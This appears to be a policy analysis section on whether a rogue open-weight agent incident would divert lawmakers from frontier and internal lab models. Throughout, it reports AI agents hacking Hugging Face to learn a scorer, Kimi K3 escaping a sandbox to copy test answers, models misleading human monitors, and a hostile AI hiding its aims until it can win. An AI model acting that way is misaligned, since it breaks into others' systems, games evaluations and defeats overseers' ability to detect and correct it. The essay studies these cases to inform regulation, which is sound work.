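Officials are probably targeting the wrong problem if their rule names a country or a company but sets no level of danger. Another sign is that they wanted the same rule before the incident for other reasons, or would trade it away in a tariff negotiation. The clearest sign would be an investigators' report that an agent got in through a factory-set password while nobody was monitoring it, followed by a law that dealt only with publishing weights. The next agent could then get in the same way.

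## Whether attention would leave frontier systems

The fifth condition is that the lesson carries over to frontier systems. After an ownerless incident, officials could write sensible rules for open models and still end up less prepared for a failure at OpenAI or Anthropic, because the incident had drawn their attention away. People might take one clumsy agent as typical of how AI fails, lawmakers might spend the little time they have for AI on the problem everyone can see, or companies that sell closed models might persuade people that openness was the cause.

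### Taking a clumsy failure as typical

A rogue agent running on a trailing model would probably make silly mistakes, such as leaving its notes on a victim's server. People who read about these mistakes could conclude that rogue AI is a nuisance that any competent administrator can handle, and assume the same of much stronger systems.

Frontier incidents have already drawn some dismissive responses. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* describes how "debunkings" that blame poor programming or bad security habits quickly follow each frightening report about agents. Its two writers, long-standing critics of environmental alarmism, see little evidence that the Hugging Face agents acted of their own volition. They still think such software can do terrible damage, but a less careful reader could accept the debunking and overlook that danger.

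Kimi K3's escape in August gave people their best chance so far to generalise from an open model's mild failure. *While American AI Models Race to Commit Felonies, China's Kimi Broke Out* (2026), a Gizmodo article reposted by ChinaTechNews, mentioned an online joke that a company should be embarrassed if its AI hasn't committed a cybercrime yet. The article likened Kimi K3 to a student who notices that the teacher has left the exam answers on a table, and the American models to burglars. The comparison made the closed models look worse, which drew attention towards them.

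### What a weak system's failure shows about a capable one

In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Alexander expects a hostile superintelligence to hide until it can win. He compares it to Imperial Japan before the attack on Pearl Harbor, but thinks it would be too smart to misjudge its chances as Japan did. If he is right, people could learn little about such a system from the failures of clumsy agents or from its own good behaviour.

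The size of this effect depends on how well a hostile system can hide. Suppose an observer thinks a system is equally likely to be hostile or safe, and that a safe system never raises a false alarm. If a hostile system had a 90 per cent chance of revealing itself within a year, a year without an alarm would lower the probability that the system is hostile from 50 to 9 per cent. If that chance were only 5 per cent, the probability would fall only to 49 per cent.

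The reply to Alexander is that a visible failure still shows that training can produce aims nobody wanted and that safeguards can fail. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to find out how a scorer worked, though OpenAI hadn't asked them to, and Kimi K3 copied the answers without Frontier asking it to. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* explains one likely source of such behaviour. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for completing tasks, so it may learn to get round a safety restriction if that earns a higher score. Developers of open and closed models both train this way, so a failure in one is a reason to look for the same flaw in the other.

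Both arguments can be right. A clumsy failure should make people think it more likely that stronger models have unwanted aims, but they wouldn't learn from it how to find those aims in a model that hides them. How suddenly models would gain the ability to hide their aims is still disputed. Alexander's argument is strongest for an AI that never misjudges when to act. A system well short of superintelligence might try to hide its aims and get caught, much as Japan acted and lost.

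Axios reported, according to Business Standard, that some advanced models inside AI companies have concealed their reasoning or given misleading explanations that satisfied human monitors. The claim comes from people Axios spoke to, not from published tests, so it needs checking. If it is accurate, the most useful warnings would come from models inside those companies, and trailing open models would reach the same stage months later.

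### Where legislative time goes

Open models can take up officials' time even without an incident. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026) described the Trump administration and Congress as grappling with how to respond to Kimi K3. Officials were worried because a Chinese start-up had come close to the best American products, not because the model had escaped. AI Central's *Cui Bono* adds that sanctions legislation advanced in Congress at about the same time.

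The new Congress may also find it easiest to act on China. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the podcast host Wiblin expects a strong AI bill to remain difficult to pass, even though Democrats will hold at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. A bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes 67 there and 290 in the House. He thinks Congress could pass some measures now, including stronger export controls, action against chip smuggling and a requirement that American companies stop China from stealing their model weights. He is less sure of support for incident reporting and kill switches.

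Some of these measures would help with frontier systems too. Better protection for weights would make it harder for a spy to steal a closed model, and probably also for a rogue agent to copy its own weights out of the company. But chip controls would not help if an American laboratory failed to monitor its agents.

An incident can also increase the total time lawmakers spend on AI, so whether it takes attention away from frontier models depends on the size of that increase as well as on where the new attention goes. Suppose a committee spends ten days a year on AI, all on frontier models. If an ownerless incident raised the total to 25 days and open models took 13, frontier models would get 12, two more than before. If the total rose only to 15 and open models still took 13, frontier models would get two.

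Lawmakers may also avoid open models because they don't know what to do about them. Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers University, told a September panel that "no one knows how to deal with distributed open weight models", according to Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming 'Tokenocracy' Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026). A legislator who wants to show results after an incident might find it easier to write rules for the large laboratories, which would unintentionally benefit frontier safety.

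### Blaming openness

After an ownerless incident, a company that sells closed models could reasonably say that nobody should have published the weights, because publication would explain why nobody could switch the agent off. But closed models have also broken rules, so publication wouldn't explain why the agent had started breaking them. Someone who confused these two questions could wrongly conclude that closed models don't go rogue.

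There is little evidence that officials or companies used Kimi K3's escape to argue for restricting open models. Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate* noted that supporters of restrictions could cite the escape as proof that open models lack adequate safeguards, but neither it nor The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) quotes an official or a closed developer doing so. The White House's earlier complaints about Kimi K3 concerned distillation and banned chips.

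Singer, Frontier's chief executive, came closest when he blamed Kimi K3's missing guardrails on its being publicly available, according to Business Standard. This reasoning is weak, because a developer can train a model to respect limits before publishing it. Users may later remove that training, but nobody has reported that Frontier did. If Kimi K3 lacked guardrails in the test, the more likely reason is how Moonshot trained it.

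Closed developers have sought limits on open models for other reasons. Business Standard reports that OpenAI and Anthropic asked the US government to consider restricting open releases linked to unauthorised distillation. OpenAI nevertheless backed the industry letter in favour of open models, but Anthropic did not. Some people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. Amodei (2026), in *Our position on open-weights models*, denied this and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI, and he wrote that whether the weights are public makes no difference to that danger.

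Amodei's critics weren't persuaded. *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry’s Black Sheep*, in The American Conservative, argues that the company's talk of safety hides a wish to control the technology. AI Central finds that Anthropic's proposals match its commercial interests, though it concedes that the safety tests Amodei wants would apply to closed models too. A proposal can be both profitable and right, so a better way to judge a closed developer's sincerity is by whether it would accept the same tests for models it uses only internally.

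Closed companies might gain even from rules prompted by their own failures. AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* argues that audits, outside evaluators and federal assessments need legal and compliance departments that the largest laboratories can afford and many open-weight developers can't. It also says that the remedies proposed in September addressed none of the engineering behind the July attack, such as sandbox design. That objection goes too far, because an evaluator working inside a laboratory could inspect its sandboxes. The point about cost is stronger, and lawmakers could address it by exempting small developers whose models are far from dangerous.

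### How far the frontier would have moved

Even if lawmakers understood an incident perfectly, their law would apply to later systems. The earlier formula for the gap in task length, 2^(L/D), where L is the open models' lag and D the doubling time, can include this delay. If it takes R months to pass a law and put it into effect, then on the day it applies frontier models can handle tasks

2^((L + R)/D)

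times as long as the model in the incident could. With a lag of 5 months, within the measured range, 12 months for the law and a doubling every 4 months, the result is 2^(17/4), or about 19. If the rogue agent could do tasks that take a skilled person an hour, the law would first apply to models that can do more than two working days' worth.

Most of this gap comes from the time it takes to legislate. The open-weight model's lag contributes a factor of 2.4 and the 12 months of legislating contribute a factor of 8, so a law prompted by a failure at the frontier would still be a factor of 8 behind. The calculation assumes that progress is steady, that the incident is recognized immediately, and that the model's lag in task length equals its general lag. The table changes one assumption at a time.

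| Change | Frontier task length relative to the incident model |
| --- | --- |
| None | 19 times |
| Task length doubles every 5 months | 11 times |
| Task length doubles every 7 months | 5 times |
| Developers pause for 3 months after the incident | 11 times |
| Progress slows to one doubling every 8 months after the incident | 7 times |
| Frontier progress stops until the law applies | 2.4 times |
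| Nobody recognises the incident for 7 months | 64 times |
| The law takes 24 months | 152 times |

The slower doubling times, 7 months for software development and 5 for cybersecurity, come from *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* by Fist, Khan and colleagues. With the 7-month figure, the gap is less than a third of the original estimate even if nobody slows down on purpose.

A deliberate slowdown would also help a lot. If the pace of progress halved on the day of the incident, the frontier would be about 7 times ahead of the incident model when the law began to apply. But the slowdown would have to cover every leading developer, including the models they use only internally. If one company paused while its rivals continued, the frontier would keep moving at nearly the same speed.

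Twelve months may be optimistic for a law. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) recall in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer organised nine private forums on AI in 2023. Bills on deceptive election material, high-risk AI and personal data then failed despite support from both parties. The executive branch can move much faster. In June it restricted Anthropic's newest models and reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. But Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that both restrictions ended within weeks after informal negotiations. Even if the executive branch responded to a first incident in time, its restrictions could lapse before the next one.

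A model that handles tasks 19 times as long isn't necessarily 19 times as dangerous. In *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, the blogger Zvi quotes METR's estimate that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of at least 16 hours half the time, with a plausible range from 8.5 to 55 hours. One commentator he quotes put the model's limit at under four hours for an 80 per cent success rate. An agent that had to stay hidden through many steps would need the higher reliability, so the 50 per cent figure overstates what it could do.

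A law can also allow for progress in AI. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal from November, would have federal agencies define hazard levels for AI, as they already do for dangerous pathogens, and require stronger safeguards at each level. A model 19 times ahead of the one in the incident would fall into a higher level. Examiners would still need tests that work on a model that strong, and METR already considers its time-horizon measurements unreliable above 16 hours.

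### Rules about hacking and rules about control

An ownerless incident would probably look like a hacking case. Some campaigners on AI risk therefore fear that lawmakers would regulate cyberattacks but not loss of control, unless someone had already explained the larger danger to them. The two kinds of rules overlap, but a cybersecurity law might require software companies to fix flaws faster or bar AI companies from helping criminals. Neither requirement would cover an agent that secretly falsified safety research inside its own laboratory without touching anyone else's computer.

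American policy in the first half of 2026 gives some support to this fear. In June, Trump signed an executive order on "Cyber and AI". Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, by a former White House staff member, argues that the order's supposedly voluntary tests became a licensing system in practice, although nobody knew what a company had to do to get a licence. The order put pressure on the right companies, those with closed frontier models. But officials were mainly concerned with what people could do with those models, and a model that passes tests for this can still behave badly on its own.

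By November the framework with hazard levels listed loss of control separately from cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. The summer's incidents had probably helped officials understand the distinction, because agents had broken into companies without any criminal asking them to.

Researchers can also prepare an explanation before the event. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist, helped write a "pre-mortem" at Harvard's Belfer Center on a terrorist attack that uses AI and kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or costs over a billion dollars. He told Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) that he hoped to prevent such an attack or, failing that, to better inform the discussion afterwards. He expects the cause to be either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed one, so people who had read his paper would be less likely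 to blame openness alone. The paper is about misuse, but a similar one on an ownerless agent could identify which of the agent's failings frontier models share.

### Models used inside laboratories

The systems most likely to lose attention are those that a company uses but hasn't released. If lawmakers responded to an ownerless incident with rules on publishing weights, those rules wouldn't cover a model kept inside a laboratory. Business Standard reports that employees at leading companies have told Axios that some unreleased models are far more capable than the public ones.

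Toh (2026), a researcher at the Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases. A week earlier, *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh, 2026) called for an inquiry into systemic failures, leading to meaningful regulation. The attack on Hugging Face illustrates why internal use matters, because an unreleased model did most of the damage.

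*Landmark new METR report* (Wiblin, 2026) says METR concluded in May 2026 that AI models at the four leading companies it studied could already start small unauthorised deployments there. Wiblin adds that transparency laws in California, New York and the European Union cover models only once companies start selling them to the public. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning think laboratories have often not put internal safeguards in place.

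Internal models are also harder for outsiders to discuss. Thousands of people can test an open model and publish what they find, so after an incident there would be plenty of evidence about its faults but very little about those of a stronger private model. Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend letting the government and the public see more of how companies automate AI research. This would help lawmakers compare the two kinds of model before deciding which needs more attention.

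### Why the laboratories are still at the centre

So far, most of the evidence is against attention leaving frontier systems. On 4 August, while Washington was arguing about Kimi K3, the administration decided that its new checks would apply only to closed frontier models, exempting all open models, including foreign ones, according to Kommersant's *Победа открытых весов* (2026). The Russian newspaper attributes the decision to lobbying by more than 270 companies, so it doesn't prove that officials thought closed models were more dangerous. The details were also hard to judge because the administration refused to publish its framework, as Leicht complained the next day in *Locked Down*.

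The reaction in September is clearer evidence. AI Central lists a resignation, a threat report, new California laws, a Senate bill and calls to slow down in one week, and traces them to the attack on Hugging Face. By then the public had known about Kimi K3's escape for a month. In October, the Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* described the year's AI policy as mostly about frontier models. Cato, a libertarian think tank, worries about unchecked government power over AI companies, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the case for regulating them.

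Closed models went rogue first, which probably helped keep attention on frontier systems. *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026), a commentary from late July, argued that the attack had complicated the claim that open models are riskier, especially since Hugging Face had used one to defend itself. If an ownerless incident happened now, reporters would already know about the earlier closed-model incident and could ask what models several months more advanced might do.

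That memory may fade after a much worse event. The July attack did modest damage, and an ownerless agent that shut down hospitals would probably push it out of the news. This shift in attention would do the most harm if it came before Congress had passed a law on frontier models. Once a law required regular audits inside laboratories, the audits would continue even if public attention moved elsewhere.
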